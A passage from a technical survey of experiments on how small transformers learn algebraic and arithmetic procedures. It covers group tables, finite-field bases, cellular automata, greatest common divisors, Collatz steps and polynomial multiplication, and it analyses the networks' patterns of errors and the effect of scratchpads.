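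**Identity recognition.** If one of the two elements is the identity, the answer is the other one. The network raises the scores of both letters in the question and lowers the score of the one it has recognised as the identity. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates questions with an identity element from the rest. Pushing the activity along this direction made the network answer with one of the two letters in 99.2% of cases where neither was correct. Adding a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity led the network to choose the right-hand letter in 96.1% of cases, and the reverse led it to choose the left-hand letter in 79.6%.

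To test for cancellation, the researchers looked for two separate parts of the network's internal activity, one for the set of possible answers and one for the answers already ruled out. They then moved the first part from one sequence to another. If the network uses cancellation, it should now answer with the element that is possible in the first sequence and not ruled out in the second. It did so in more than 99% of cases. Moving the other part also worked, except on questions involving the identity element, which the network evidently handles differently.

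These findings are much stronger evidence for a mechanism than accuracy alone. They also explain why the network transfers to new groups, since copying a repeated fact, recognising an identity and cancelling are valid in every group.

But the network had only partly learned associativity, which says that (xy)z = x(yz). On questions designed to be answered by using associativity to chain facts together, accuracy was 60% with 50 facts and 40% with 200. The results on other structures were consistent with this. A finite quasigroup obeys the cancellation law but need not be associative or have an identity. The network scored up to 100% on quasigroup questions answerable by cancellation, but never exceeded 50% on new quasigroup questions in general. Accuracy was near zero on magmas, whose operation need not follow any law. The other entries of an arbitrary table do not determine a missing one,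 so this result is not evidence of a defect.

Even cancellation was not exact. In groups, accuracy on questions that cancellation could settle fell from 97% with 50 facts to 76% with 200. Extra facts can only rule out more wrong answers, so a program that performed the elimination exactly would not get worse. The cause of the drop isn't clear.

The result suggests a practical way to present a new field in polynomial algebra. The elements of F₇ form the group C₇ under addition, and the nonzero elements form C₆ under multiplication, so a sequence could list facts about both operations, using random letters for the elements. The network would also have to learn how the two operations interact, as in a(b + c) = ab + ac, which it cannot learn from a task with only one operation per group.

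### The same field in different coordinates

A network can fail when the notation changes, even if it was trained on the same multiplication rule. Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied this in *From Symmetry to Invariance* using F₈, a field with eight elements. Its elements have the form x₀ + x₁α + x₂α², where each xᵢ is 0 or 1, 1 + 1 = 0, and α³ = α + 1. F₈ differs from arithmetic modulo 8, where 2 × 4 = 0 and division by a nonzero number is not always possible.

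The three bits describe an element relative to the basis 1, α, α². (This is a basis in the linear-algebra sense, not a Gröbner basis.) A different basis gives the same element different bits and usually changes the multiplication table. Squaring every element of a basis, however, gives a new basis with the same table, so the 168 ordered bases of F₈ fall into 56 groups of three, each with its own table. Zhang and Zhang trained on two bases from each group and tested on the third, so every multiplication table in the test had already occurred in training.

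All the networks were small transformers with two layers, one attention head per layer and 32 numbers per token. They had to multiply two elements written in a basis held out of training.

| Information or method | Exact accuracy on held-out bases |
|---|---|
| Only the two elements | 34.4% |
| The elements and a matrix that describes the basis | 34.2% |
| The elements and a label for the multiplication table | 100% |
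| Convert to a reference basis, multiply, convert back | 91.2% |
| Convert the basis to a canonical form, then look up the table | 99.7% |

Always giving the most common product for each pair of elements also scores 34.4%. The basis matrix contains everything needed to find the product, but the network did no better with it than without it. The network's perfect score with the label doesn't show that it learned algebra either, because every test input with a label had already appeared in training with the same answer.

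The conversion method uses two separately trained networks. One multiplies a vector by a matrix, and the other multiplies elements in the reference basis. An ordinary program computes the inverse matrix needed to convert back. The researchers removed every matrix needed for the test bases, including the inverses, from the training data, so the 91.2% measures transfer to new matrices. It is the average of five runs that ranged from 72% to 100%. The researchers supplied the sequence of operations, so the result is evidence that networks can learn the individual steps, but not that they can discover how to combine them.

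For the canonical form, a network learns to turn the matrix of a basis into the matrix of its squared version. Applying it twice gives all three members of the group. A program then picks the one that comes first in a fixed order and looks up its label. The near-perfect score looks less surprising once the squaring step is written out:

(x₀ + x₁α + x₂α²)² = x₀ + x₂α + (x₁ + x₂)α².

So the network only has to copy two of the bits and add one pair, in the same way for every basis. Some test matrices also appeared in training as answers, though not as inputs.

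In F₁₆ the same methods were much less reliable. The conversion method averaged 31%, with one run at 90% and the other four below 24%. Squaring is still a fixed rule that only copies and adds bits, and the squaring network got every training example right. On held-out bases it got 93% of the individual bits right but only 33% of whole matrices. A network that had learned the rule would have got these right too, so perfect training accuracy did not mean that the network had learned even this simple rule.

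### A missing entry and a missing combination

In all these tests, either the input contains information about the new case or the training data includes an equivalent one. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, asks whether a network can learn part of a rule that never appears directly in its training data.

Gray's main experiment uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change together according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s. The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by excluding from the loss every position where its pattern occurred.

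Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct result is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. Of the other four, 000 gives 0 and the three with a single 1 give 1. A method that predicts from the most similar patterns therefore wrongly gives 0 for 111. Gray proves that the same error occurs whichever pattern is hidden, for several standard methods including nearest neighbours, Gaussian processes with a common kernel, and random forests.

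The two-layer transformer can still recover the entry because it predicts four steps in a row. A wrong value for 111 at one step causes errors in neighbouring cells at the next, and the loss does count those errors. Only eight of the initial 80 short runs succeeded. With longer training, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the six patterns that had always failed. Gray analysed the network's function in two runs with perfect accuracy on the hidden pattern and found that it computed the correct rule for all eight patterns.

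This is a convincing counterexample to the view that transformers can only predict by similarity to training examples. But training can still determine the hidden entry, because it has only two possible values and just one of them fits the later steps. In a related experiment with a rule that looks at five cells, networks trained on only one step scored 63.1% on the hidden patterns, about the same as the 62.5% from always giving their most common result. Networks trained on four steps scored 96.7% when their predicted probabilities fed directly into the next step. Accuracy stayed high with up to 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but fell to 55% with 16 hidden.

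The same mechanism could probably recover a missing product such as 3 × 5 in F₇, if longer calculations in the training data depended on it. But a network trained only on F₇ could not learn the arithmetic of F₁₁ this way, because no training answer depends on that arithmetic.

Gray's second experiment holds out a combination of familiar operations. The network receives five whole numbers between 0 and 63, called a, b, c, d and u. They satisfy

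(a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c = d,

where ∘₁ and ∘₂ are two of seven operations on binary numbers, such as AND, OR, XOR and shifting the digits. The network must identify both operations, write the intermediate value e = a ∘₁ b, and then apply the second operation to e and u. Of the 49 ordered pairs of operations, Gray trained on 48 and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 49.

Accuracy on the held-out pair averaged 41.8%. The averages for individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, and the best single run reached 78.6%. The other two runs on that pair scored 37.0% and 47.6%. Four pairs that Gray studied in detail show the range:

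| Held-out pair | Transformer | Transformer without intermediate steps | Kernel ridge regression | Learned tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 29.1% | 13.8% | 100% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 33.3% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 99.8% |

Kernel ridge regression, which predicts by weighting training examples according to their similarity to the input, averaged 4.3% over all pairs. Nearest neighbours and a multilayer perceptron scored zero throughout. These comparisons are less demanding than they look, because nearest neighbours copies its answer from a stored example and so can never output a pair absent from those examples. The methods also received the inputs as raw numbers, which places 31 and 32 close together even though they differ in all six binary digits.

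Training the network to write only the names of the operations, without the intermediate values, reduced accuracy by 21 to 44 percentage points. The 41.8% is therefore not a result of end-to-end training. Replacing the operation symbols with arbitrary letters made little difference overall, as expected for a network trained from scratch.

Gray changed some of the inputs to find out which numbers the network used. When he replaced c and d with values that fitted a different second operation, or a and b with values that fitted a different first one, the network output the new operation in 77 to 100% of cases. Changing a and b left its answer for the second operation intact in at least 94% of cases. This is good evidence that the network identifies the two operations separately, which would let it identify a new pair, but it does not show that it does so by an exact calculation. If the second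 operation is OR, for example, every binary digit that is 1 in c must also be 1 in d. A network could learn such patterns and often predict the operation from c and d without calculating a ∘₁ b.

The last column of the table shows results for a method that estimates each operation's table from the 48 training pairs, then tries all 49 combinations and keeps one that fits. It scored at least 99.2% on the seven held-out pairs for which Gray reports it, so the training data contained enough information to solve those pairs almost perfectly. The transformer scored 88% to 94% on the pairs it had trained on, so most of its errors on the held-out pairs came from failing to recombine operations it could already handle.

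## What the pattern of errors reveals

Accuracy measures how often a network is wrong but not what it writes when it is wrong. Any hypothesis about what a network has learned predicts which inputs it will get wrong and what it will write instead. The c = 1 rule, for example, gives a predictable wrong basis whenever c is not 1. A network that ran Buchberger's algorithm with occasional arithmetic errors would fail mostly on long computations, and its wrong answers would vary. With enough wrong answers, a researcher can often work out which rule a network follows without looking inside it.

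### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division. For example, 160 divided by 120 leaves a remainder of 40, and 120 divided by 40 leaves no remainder, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million and their GCDs, with no intermediate steps. He wrote the numbers in various bases, and the networks' performance depended heavily on the base, even though the base should not matter to Euclid's algorithm.

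| Base | Accuracy on random pairs | GCDs from 1 to 100 answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 11 | 61.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 61.3% | 2 |
| 420 | 96.8% | 38 |

The middle column is misleading because about 61% of random pairs have GCD 1, so a network that always outputs 1 scores 61%. For the last column, Charton used a test set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100.

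Three rules describe nearly all the outputs in these experiments:

- The network gives the same answer to almost every pair with the same GCD.
- The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base. In base 10, they are 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, multiplied by 1, 5 or 25.
- For any other GCD, it answers with the largest of these values that divides the true GCD.

The numbers 150,030 and 240,060 have GCD 30. In base 10, the largest value on the list that divides 30 is 10, so the rules predict 10. In base 2, the list contains only powers of 2, so the rules predict 2. Charton's networks gave these answers on 100% of the test pairs with GCD 30.

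The rules also predict the accuracy. The share of random pairs with GCD k is 6/(π²k²), and summing this over the 15 products for base 10 gives 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. Thirteen of the 15 products are at most 100, which matches the last column.

In base 10, a number's last digits show whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. The network had apparently learned to use these digits to compute the part of the GCD made up of 2s and 5s, with powers of 2 up to 16 and powers of 5 up to 25. For most random pairs, this part equals the full GCD. Mistakes in carrying out Euclid's algorithm would not produce this pattern of errors. Making the network larger barely improved accuracy. In base 30, a network with under 300,000 parameters scored 93.3%, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

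The training distribution mattered much more. When Charton drew numbers uniformly up to a million, 90% of them were above 100,000. He then made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones, and the base-10 network went from 13 correct GCDs to 48. The best base, 2401, reached 73. Its 27 failures still followed the third rule. The network answered 1 when the GCD was one of the 16 primes from 29 to 97, 7 when it was 49, and 27 when it was 81. The other failures were multiples of these numbers. Also making large GCDs more common raised the best result to 91, and the only remaining failures were the nine primes from 59 to 97.

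Charton describes the network's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) as a sieve, unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. The network learns one prime or prime power at a time, and learning 23 does not give it the answer for 29. Progress can also be abrupt. A network trained on numbers written in base 1000 showed no visible improvement for about 100 rounds of training, then its accuracy on GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five rounds.

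When all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common in training, the network's base-10 accuracy on random pairs was 81% after one round, 6% after the next and 4% after the one after that. The network still grouped together all pairs whose GCD had no factor of 2 or 5 (GCDs such as 1, 3, 7 and 9). It answered 1 for the whole group in the first of these rounds, 11 or 19 in the second and 73 in the third. No GCD in the group was more common than the others in training, so the network's answer changed between rounds. Its ability to sort pairs into groups hardly changed as its accuracy fell.

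### Loops of the wrong length

Euclid's algorithm leaves no trace in these errors, but in another arithmetic task the wrong answers look like an interrupted run of the real algorithm. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used the "long Collatz step". Start with an odd number n and replace it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halve until the result is odd. Starting from 53, this gives

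53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5.

Here the first loop runs once (k = 1) and the second runs four times (k′ = 4). Once both lengths are known, a single formula gives the answer:

((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For 53, that is 80/16 = 5.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million examples with n up to 10¹². Accuracy was 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but only 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3, and it was generally higher in even bases than in odd ones. In every base, accuracy rose in jumps. At each jump, the network began to solve nearly all the numbers with a new pair of loop lengths, k and k′. The order was always the same, starting with the shortest loops. Since 1/2^(k+k′) of odd numbers have loop lengths k and k′, a network's accuracy can be predicted from the pairs it solves.

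| Loop lengths (k, k′) solved | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 24.8% in base 3 |
| also (2, 1) | 37.5% | 37.3% in base 11 |
| also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3% | 55.4% in base 5 |
| also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% | 71.4% in base 21 |

The base-27 network solved numbers with k = 1 only up to k′ = 3. For 53, which needs k′ = 4, the pattern predicts the answer 10, one halving short of the correct 5. Nearly all its outputs for such numbers had this error. Overall, 71% of its answers were right and another 22% were the right answer multiplied by a power of 2. When the first loop was too long, the networks usually computed the formula with k′ = 1 and the largest k they had learned. Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of failures the calculation was correct but used the wrong loop lengths.

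These networks had not learned the algorithm, which repeats its first loop until the current number is even, with no limit of 10 repetitions. Even the base-24 network, which was 99.7% accurate, failed on every number that needed 11 or more repetitions, as one odd number in 1,024 does.

The errors fit a growing list of exact formulas, one for each pair of loop lengths, together with a way of choosing among them. Each formula works like a shallow exact solution for its own class of numbers, and the list ends at some length. "Pattern matching" is also a poor description of this behavior. The first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different answers, and almost none of the test numbers had appeared in training. A network that copied from similar examples would not be expected to miss by an exact factor of 2 or 4.

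Polynomial reduction also has a loop whose length depends on the input. A network trained for reduction could be checked similarly, by comparing its wrong remainders with the polynomials that the exact algorithm reaches one or two steps before the end.

The remedy that worked for GCDs does not work here. When Charton and Narayanan made long first loops as common in training as short ones, the base-24 network reached 100% accuracy, but accuracy in the odd bases fell to about 1% or less.

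### Errors in a chain of steps

If a network writes out its steps, a researcher can see where it goes wrong. Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal did this in *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities* (2021), using small transformers to expand and simplify expressions such as (2x²)(3x + 4) + (5x)(3x). One network had to write out each step as it simplified each factor, multiplied out each product, and then added the results. A second network gave the final polynomial directly. The best settings gave the following results for polynomials in one variable.

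| Polynomials | Single steps right | Every step right | Final answer given directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coefficients | 99.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% |
| Large coefficients | 96.3% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| Many terms | 95.8% | 76.3% | 89.8% |

Multiplying out products caused between 70% and 100% of the wrong steps. Part of the difficulty was ordinary arithmetic. In a separate test, the networks soon reached 99% accuracy at adding four-digit and nine-digit numbers but never exceeded 1% at multiplying them. Agarwal and colleagues let a calculator do the arithmetic, so the network could write [3*4] instead of 12. With large coefficients, the share of problems with every step right rose from 84.6% to 95.7%. With higher-degree polynomials, it stayed at about 90%, so arithmetic was not the only cause of failure.

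The gap between the first two columns comes from errors compounding across steps. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps are all right with probability pⁿ. A network with 97.9% accuracy per step completes ten steps correctly with probability 0.979¹⁰, or about 81%.

The published error counts can be used to check whether errors at different steps are independent. For the polynomials with many terms, the counts imply about 6.8 steps per problem, so if errors were independent, 95.8% accuracy per step should give 75% of problems with every step right. The measured figure was 76%. When the same kind of polynomial was written in ordinary notation instead of operator-first notation, step accuracy was 94.0% over about 7.1 steps. If errors were independent, 64% of problems would be fully correct, but the measured figure was 73%, so the errors were concentrated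 in fewer problems. They did not cause one another, because the test gave the network the correct polynomial before each step. Some problems were probably harder or longer than others.

Small changes in step accuracy have large effects on long computations. If a network gets each step right with probability p, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error, which is about 33 steps for p = 0.979 and 693 for p = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this formula by assuming that steps are independent and that the network doesn't correct itself. It reports that real language models depart from the formula because their step accuracy changes during a task and they sometimes correct mistakes.

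### The subgraph-matching argument

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used errors to argue for a general claim about language models. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They also trained GPT-3 further on each task, using about 1.8 million problems for multiplication. The further-trained models were nearly perfect on problems of the sizes used in training but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included written steps.

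They drew each calculation as a graph in which every partial result is a point connected to the numbers it came from. To compute 7 × 49, for example, long multiplication finds 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then finds 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Comparing the model's written steps with this graph separates three kinds of mistake:

| Type of error | Example in 7 × 49 |
|---|---|
| Local: a wrong result from correct inputs | 7 × 9 = 53, so the carry is 5 |
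| Propagation: a correct operation on a wrong input | 28 + 5 = 33 |
| Restoration: the right value from a wrong calculation | 28 + 5 = 34 |

Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones, which Dziri and colleagues took as a sign that the models could do single steps but not combine them. When the models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed at least one wrong step. This is strong evidence that the models did not get those answers from the written steps.

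The researchers also counted how often each partial calculation in a test problem had occurred in the training data. Partial calculations in problems the model solved had occurred more often than those in problems it failed. They concluded that transformers solve such tasks by "linearized subgraph matching", meaning they recall partial calculations from training and join them together.

Higher accuracy on problems with familiar pieces does not establish that a network learned a shortcut. A network that executed long multiplication would show the same pattern if it had learned common digit combinations more reliably than rare ones. Dziri and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

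Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, object that researchers had diagnosed pattern matching after the fact without defining it. They call two pieces of input equivalent if swapping one for the other leaves the answer unchanged in at least k pairs of training examples and changes it in none. Pattern matching can then generalize only to inputs that such swaps connect to a training example, so researchers can predict before a test which inputs it cannot handle. The team trained networks on two-step tasks built from random tables, which had no other regularity to learn. Accuracy rose with k, and stayed at chance on inputs that the swaps did not connect to a training example. Polynomial algebra has many other regularities, so a network could in principle generalize beyond the connected inputs.

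Gray offers his cellular-automaton result as a counterexample, because the hidden entry had no matching piece in the training targets, but he accepts that transformers often fail on longer inputs. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) also found that transformers which write out steps can chain facts that never occurred together in training. A weaker form of the original claim has held up better. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) reports that networks learned every sub-task of a problem perfectly but needed far more data to combine them. For one task, they needed about ten times as many examples as for all the sub-tasks together.

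Dziri and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument that errors must accumulate. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε and recovers from an earlier mistake with probability at most c, its chance of being right over a long computation approaches a limit no higher than c/(c + ε). The conclusion depends on c being small. If the model recovers only by luck, c is tiny and the limit is close to zero. But a model that checks its work could have ε = 0.02 and c = 0.2, which would make the limit 91%.

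### What changed after 2023

Changes in training soon moved the boundary for multiplication. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, got 29% of four-digit by four-digit products right when Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained it on answers alone, and none of the nine-digit ones. They then trained it to write out the steps and gradually removed them from the training data. It ended up with 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit products without writing any steps. The earlier failure therefore did not come from a lack of capacity. (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) later found partial products inside a network trained in this way.)

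General-purpose models also improved. In Dziri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit products. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that by July 2026 most models solved over 90% of three-digit products without writing any reasoning, although five-digit products were still too hard for frontier models under that restriction. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right in five attempts each, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. That product is a well-known curiosity, so the models may have recalled the answer from training.

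Much of the improvement comes from long written calculations. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Accuracy still falls as the numbers get longer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits, but every model tested failed at 15. Compounding errors in a real procedure would produce this decline, but so would a limited stock of remembered pieces.

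### Errors with more than one explanation

In multiplication, small transformers tend to get the first and last digits of a product right and the middle ones wrong, and researchers have explained this in several ways. In one test in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), with a multiplier of up to two digits, accuracy was 100% at both ends of the answer and about 20% in the middle. The paper attributes this to partial products, which overlap in the middle and produce carries. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that the middle digits are the most sensitive to changes in the input. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), instead cites the weakness in the middle digits as a sign of superficial pattern matching. All three accounts predict the same errors, so it would help to test numbers with small digits,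 such as 1,012 × 2,101, whose partial products overlap but need no carries.

A single wrong answer is harder to interpret when the model samples its output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested multiplication in base 7. On six-digit numbers, the model R1-14B was right 14% of the time on its first attempt but solved 84% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Such a model can often carry out the calculation, but not reliably. Only errors that recur over many attempts point to a fixed rule.

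Even a complete description of the errors cannot distinguish between procedures with identical outputs. For example, counting final zeros in base 2 and halving repeatedly both give the power of 2 in a GCD. The problem is harder with the Collatz networks. In odd bases, they group numbers by their binary endings, which the digits do not show directly. Charton and Narayanan suspected that the networks first convert the number to binary, so they trained 108 networks on base conversion alone. Only eight reached 98% accuracy, all in easy cases where one base is a multiple of the other. How the odd-base networks find the binary ending is still unknown.

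## Experiments that add the intermediate steps to the training data

When a network writes out its steps, researchers can see where it goes wrong, but the steps may also change what it learns. To measure this effect, researchers train the same kind of network on the same task twice, once with answers that contain only the final result and once with answers that include a scratchpad of intermediate results before it. If everything else is equal, any difference in accuracy on new problems comes from the scratchpad.

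Such a comparison can show that written steps raise accuracy, but not that the network computes each step from those before it, as the algorithm does. A scratchpad also gives the network more tokens in which to compute and more symbols to learn from in every training problem, and either could raise accuracy on its own. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes two extremes for a network that reads a problem, writes one step and then writes an answer. The answer depends only on the written step in perfect step-by-step reasoning, and only on the problem in perfect skip-step reasoning. Both produce the same text when every output is correct.

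Experimenters can test whether a network uses the written steps by editing them, in the same way that they can change an internal state. If they change the −6 to −5 in a written f₃ from the worked example, only a network that uses that step should then write a different f₄.

### Cumulative products

The CALT software library comes with a simple comparison for polynomials. Kera and colleagues trained transformers to multiply several polynomials in x and y, each with degree at most 2 and at most three terms. Each network had 100,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Over F₇, one network wrote only the final product and another wrote every cumulative product. For

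f₁ = −2x² − 3x + 2, f₂ = x² − 3xy + 1 and f₃ = x − 3y − 2,

the second network first copies f₁, then writes

f₁f₂ = −2x⁴ − x³y − 3x³ + 2x²y + xy − 3x + 2,

and finally writes f₁f₂f₃, which has 13 terms.

| Task | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Integers, final product only | 81.2% |
| F₇, final product only | 31.7% |
| F₇, all cumulative products | 74.2% |

The last score counts an output as correct only if every cumulative product is right, so the steps raised the score on the final product by at least 42 points. Kera and colleagues attribute the gain to the network solving a series of simpler problems, since each step multiplies by only one small factor. That is plausible, but the scores don't show whether the network computes f₁f₂f₃ from the f₁f₂ it has written or starts again from the three factors.

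They attribute the gap between the integers and F₇ to modular arithmetic. The two tasks also differ in their coefficients, which ranged from −2 to 2 over the integers but took all seven values over F₇. They did not train a model on intermediate steps over the integers.

### Multiplying in stages

Song and colleagues split the multiplication of two polynomials into smaller operations and trained separate networks on them. According to their abstract in *SCML-2026* (Buchberger, Charton and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a conference on symbolic computation and machine learning, their goal was to find out whether learning a basic operation helps a network learn more complex ones, not to multiply faster.

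They compared three strategies. The direct strategy trains one network to write the product at once. The "collect and simplify" strategy first trains a network to write a collected product, in which terms with the same power stand together but nobody has added them yet. For 5x³ + 3x² − 4x − 8 and 2x³ − 6x² − 4x − 5, this is

10x⁶ (−30+6)x⁵ (−20−18−8)x⁴ (−25−12+24−16)x³ (−15+16+48)x² (+20+32)x + 40.

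A second network then simplifies the whole expression. In the "collect and accumulate" strategy, an ordinary program takes out each bracket and passes it to a network that only adds lists of numbers. That network writes running totals, which for the x³ bracket are 0, −25, −37, −13 and −29. It writes each total with the digits reversed and the sign last, so −37 becomes 73−. The program then replaces each bracket with its sum.

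The adding network uses a method from *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), which combines a scratchpad with position labels shared by digits of the same place value. Song and colleagues extended the method to negative numbers by treating the sign as an extra digit with its own label.

All coefficients in the problems are between −9 and 9. The table shows the share of answers mathematically equal to the correct product.

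| Polynomials | Direct | Collect and simplify | Collect and accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, degree 1 | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| One variable, degree 3 | 29.54% | 94.37% | 99.91% |
| One variable, degree 7 | 0% | 0% | 99.57% |
| Two variables, dense, degree 2 | 0.03% | 90.62% | 99.56% |
| Three variables, dense, degree 2 | 0% | 0% | 98.87% |
| Three variables, sparse | 97.23% | 98.92% | 99.27% |

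The direct network's accuracy on single coefficients shows why it fails at degree 7. The coefficient of x¹⁴ is one product, a₇b₇, but the coefficient of x⁷ is a sum of eight products, a₀b₇ + a₁b₆ + … + a₇b₀, and the network has to compute the whole sum before writing the first digit.

| Power of x | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products to add | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
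| Accuracy (%) | 45.6 | 28.2 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Below x⁷, accuracy rises again almost symmetrically, to 48.0% for the constant term, which is also a single product.

A sum is normally right only if every product is right. If the network got each product right 45.6% of the time, independently, then sums of two to five products would be right 21%, 9.5%, 4.3% and 2.0% of the time, which is close to the measured figures. For eight products, the prediction is 0.2%. The measured 0.78% is a little higher, but by a rough calculation, always writing the most common value would score nearly 0.5%. Compounding errors are therefore enough to explain the decline, though the fit doesn't prove that the network computes the products separately.

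The more surprising result is that single products are wrong more than half the time. With factors between −9 and 9, the multiplication table has only a few hundred entries, and the direct network trained on degree 1 learned it without difficulty. Perhaps the middle coefficients mask the useful part of the training signal, because they are effectively almost random for a network that cannot yet compute them.

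"Collect and simplify" scores zero at degree 7, even though the collecting network must be almost perfect, since "collect and accumulate" depends on it and scores 99.57%. So the failure lies in adding the collected numbers without running totals. Too few examples cannot be the reason, because the 100,000 training products each contain 13 sums of two or more numbers, or 1.3 million in total, while the adding network trained on one million. But the adding network also has the position labels and sees one short sum at a time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the running totals.

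The 99.57% result comes from two networks and a program working together. The program finds the brackets, sends them to the adding network and writes the results back, so neither network has to keep track of which sum belongs to which power. Song and colleagues say that an effective single-stage model is still missing. Unlike a single network with a scratchpad, this setup guarantees that the sums can depend only on the numbers the first network wrote, because the adding network never sees the original polynomials.

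Song and colleagues also gave two small language models 100 problems of each kind. Qwen-3.5-4B without long reasoning, limited to 1,024 tokens, solved 33 of the degree-1 problems and none of the harder ones. With long reasoning and up to 35,000 tokens, it solved all 100 at degree 1, 91 at degree 3 and 68 at degree 7. It took nearly six minutes per problem at degree 7. It also solved 96 of the sparse three-variable problems but none of the dense ones. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, also limited to 1,024 tokens, solved 27 problems at degree 1 and two of the rest. Results from models this small can't be used to predict how frontier systems would perform.

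### From products to larger algorithms

Pseudo-division avoids fractions in polynomial division by first multiplying the dividend by a power of the divisor's leading coefficient. For example, to divide x² by 2x + 1, it multiplies x² by 4. Since 4x² = (2x − 1)(2x + 1) + 1, the pseudo-remainder is 1. Pseudo-division is the main basic operation in Wu's method for solving polynomial systems. Wu's method computes a characteristic set instead of a Gröbner basis. A characteristic set is a triangular set of polynomials by which all the original polynomials have pseudo-remainder zero.

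Song and colleagues trained networks to write pseudo-remainders and characteristic sets directly, either from scratch or starting from a network that had already learned simpler operations. For characteristic sets, the simpler operations included pseudo-division.

| Task | From scratch | After simpler operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-division, one variable, degree 3 | 2.3% | 97.3% |
| Pseudo-division, one variable, degree 7 | 0% | 1.6% |
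| Pseudo-division, three variables, sparse | 80.7% | 87.5% |
| Characteristic sets, two variables, F₇ | 70.1% | 83.4% |
| Characteristic sets, three variables, F₇ | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| Characteristic sets, three variables, integers | 45.3% | 67.2% |

These networks write no intermediate steps, so the gain comes from the order of training. The jump from 2% to 97% suggests that the network reuses what it learned about multiplication. But the earlier training also teaches the network how polynomials are laid out as tokens, and it adds to the total training. Training a network first on copying or sorting polynomials would show how much of the gain comes from these two effects.

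### The order of the steps

The order in which a network writes its results can matter as much as whether it writes them. Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, used sequences in which each output depends on the one before. Under one rule, yᵢ = max(xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, 0) with y₁ = x₁, the inputs 3, −5, 4, −2 give the outputs 3, 0, 4, 2.

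In forward order, the network needs only the previous output and one input for each step. In reverse order, it has to write the final 2 first, which requires computing the whole chain. A later output also doesn't determine the earlier one, because y₂ = 0 implies only that y₁ was at most 5. For sequences of length 20, transformers got 99.6% of whole sequences right in forward order and 5.6% in reverse. On five other rules, they always scored 100% in forward order and between 0.1% and 9.4% in reverse.

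Both networks output the same tokens, so the number of tokens cannot explain the difference. In these tasks, it matters that each intermediate result is available when the network computes the next one.

Sato and colleagues also automated the search for a good order. They briefly trained a small network on a mixture of many orders and kept those whose loss fell fastest. Starting from random candidates, the method found a good order for sequences of up to 13 outputs, which have about six billion possible orders. With better starting candidates, it worked for sequences of up to 40. For whole-number multiplication, it found the already known trick of writing the last digit first.

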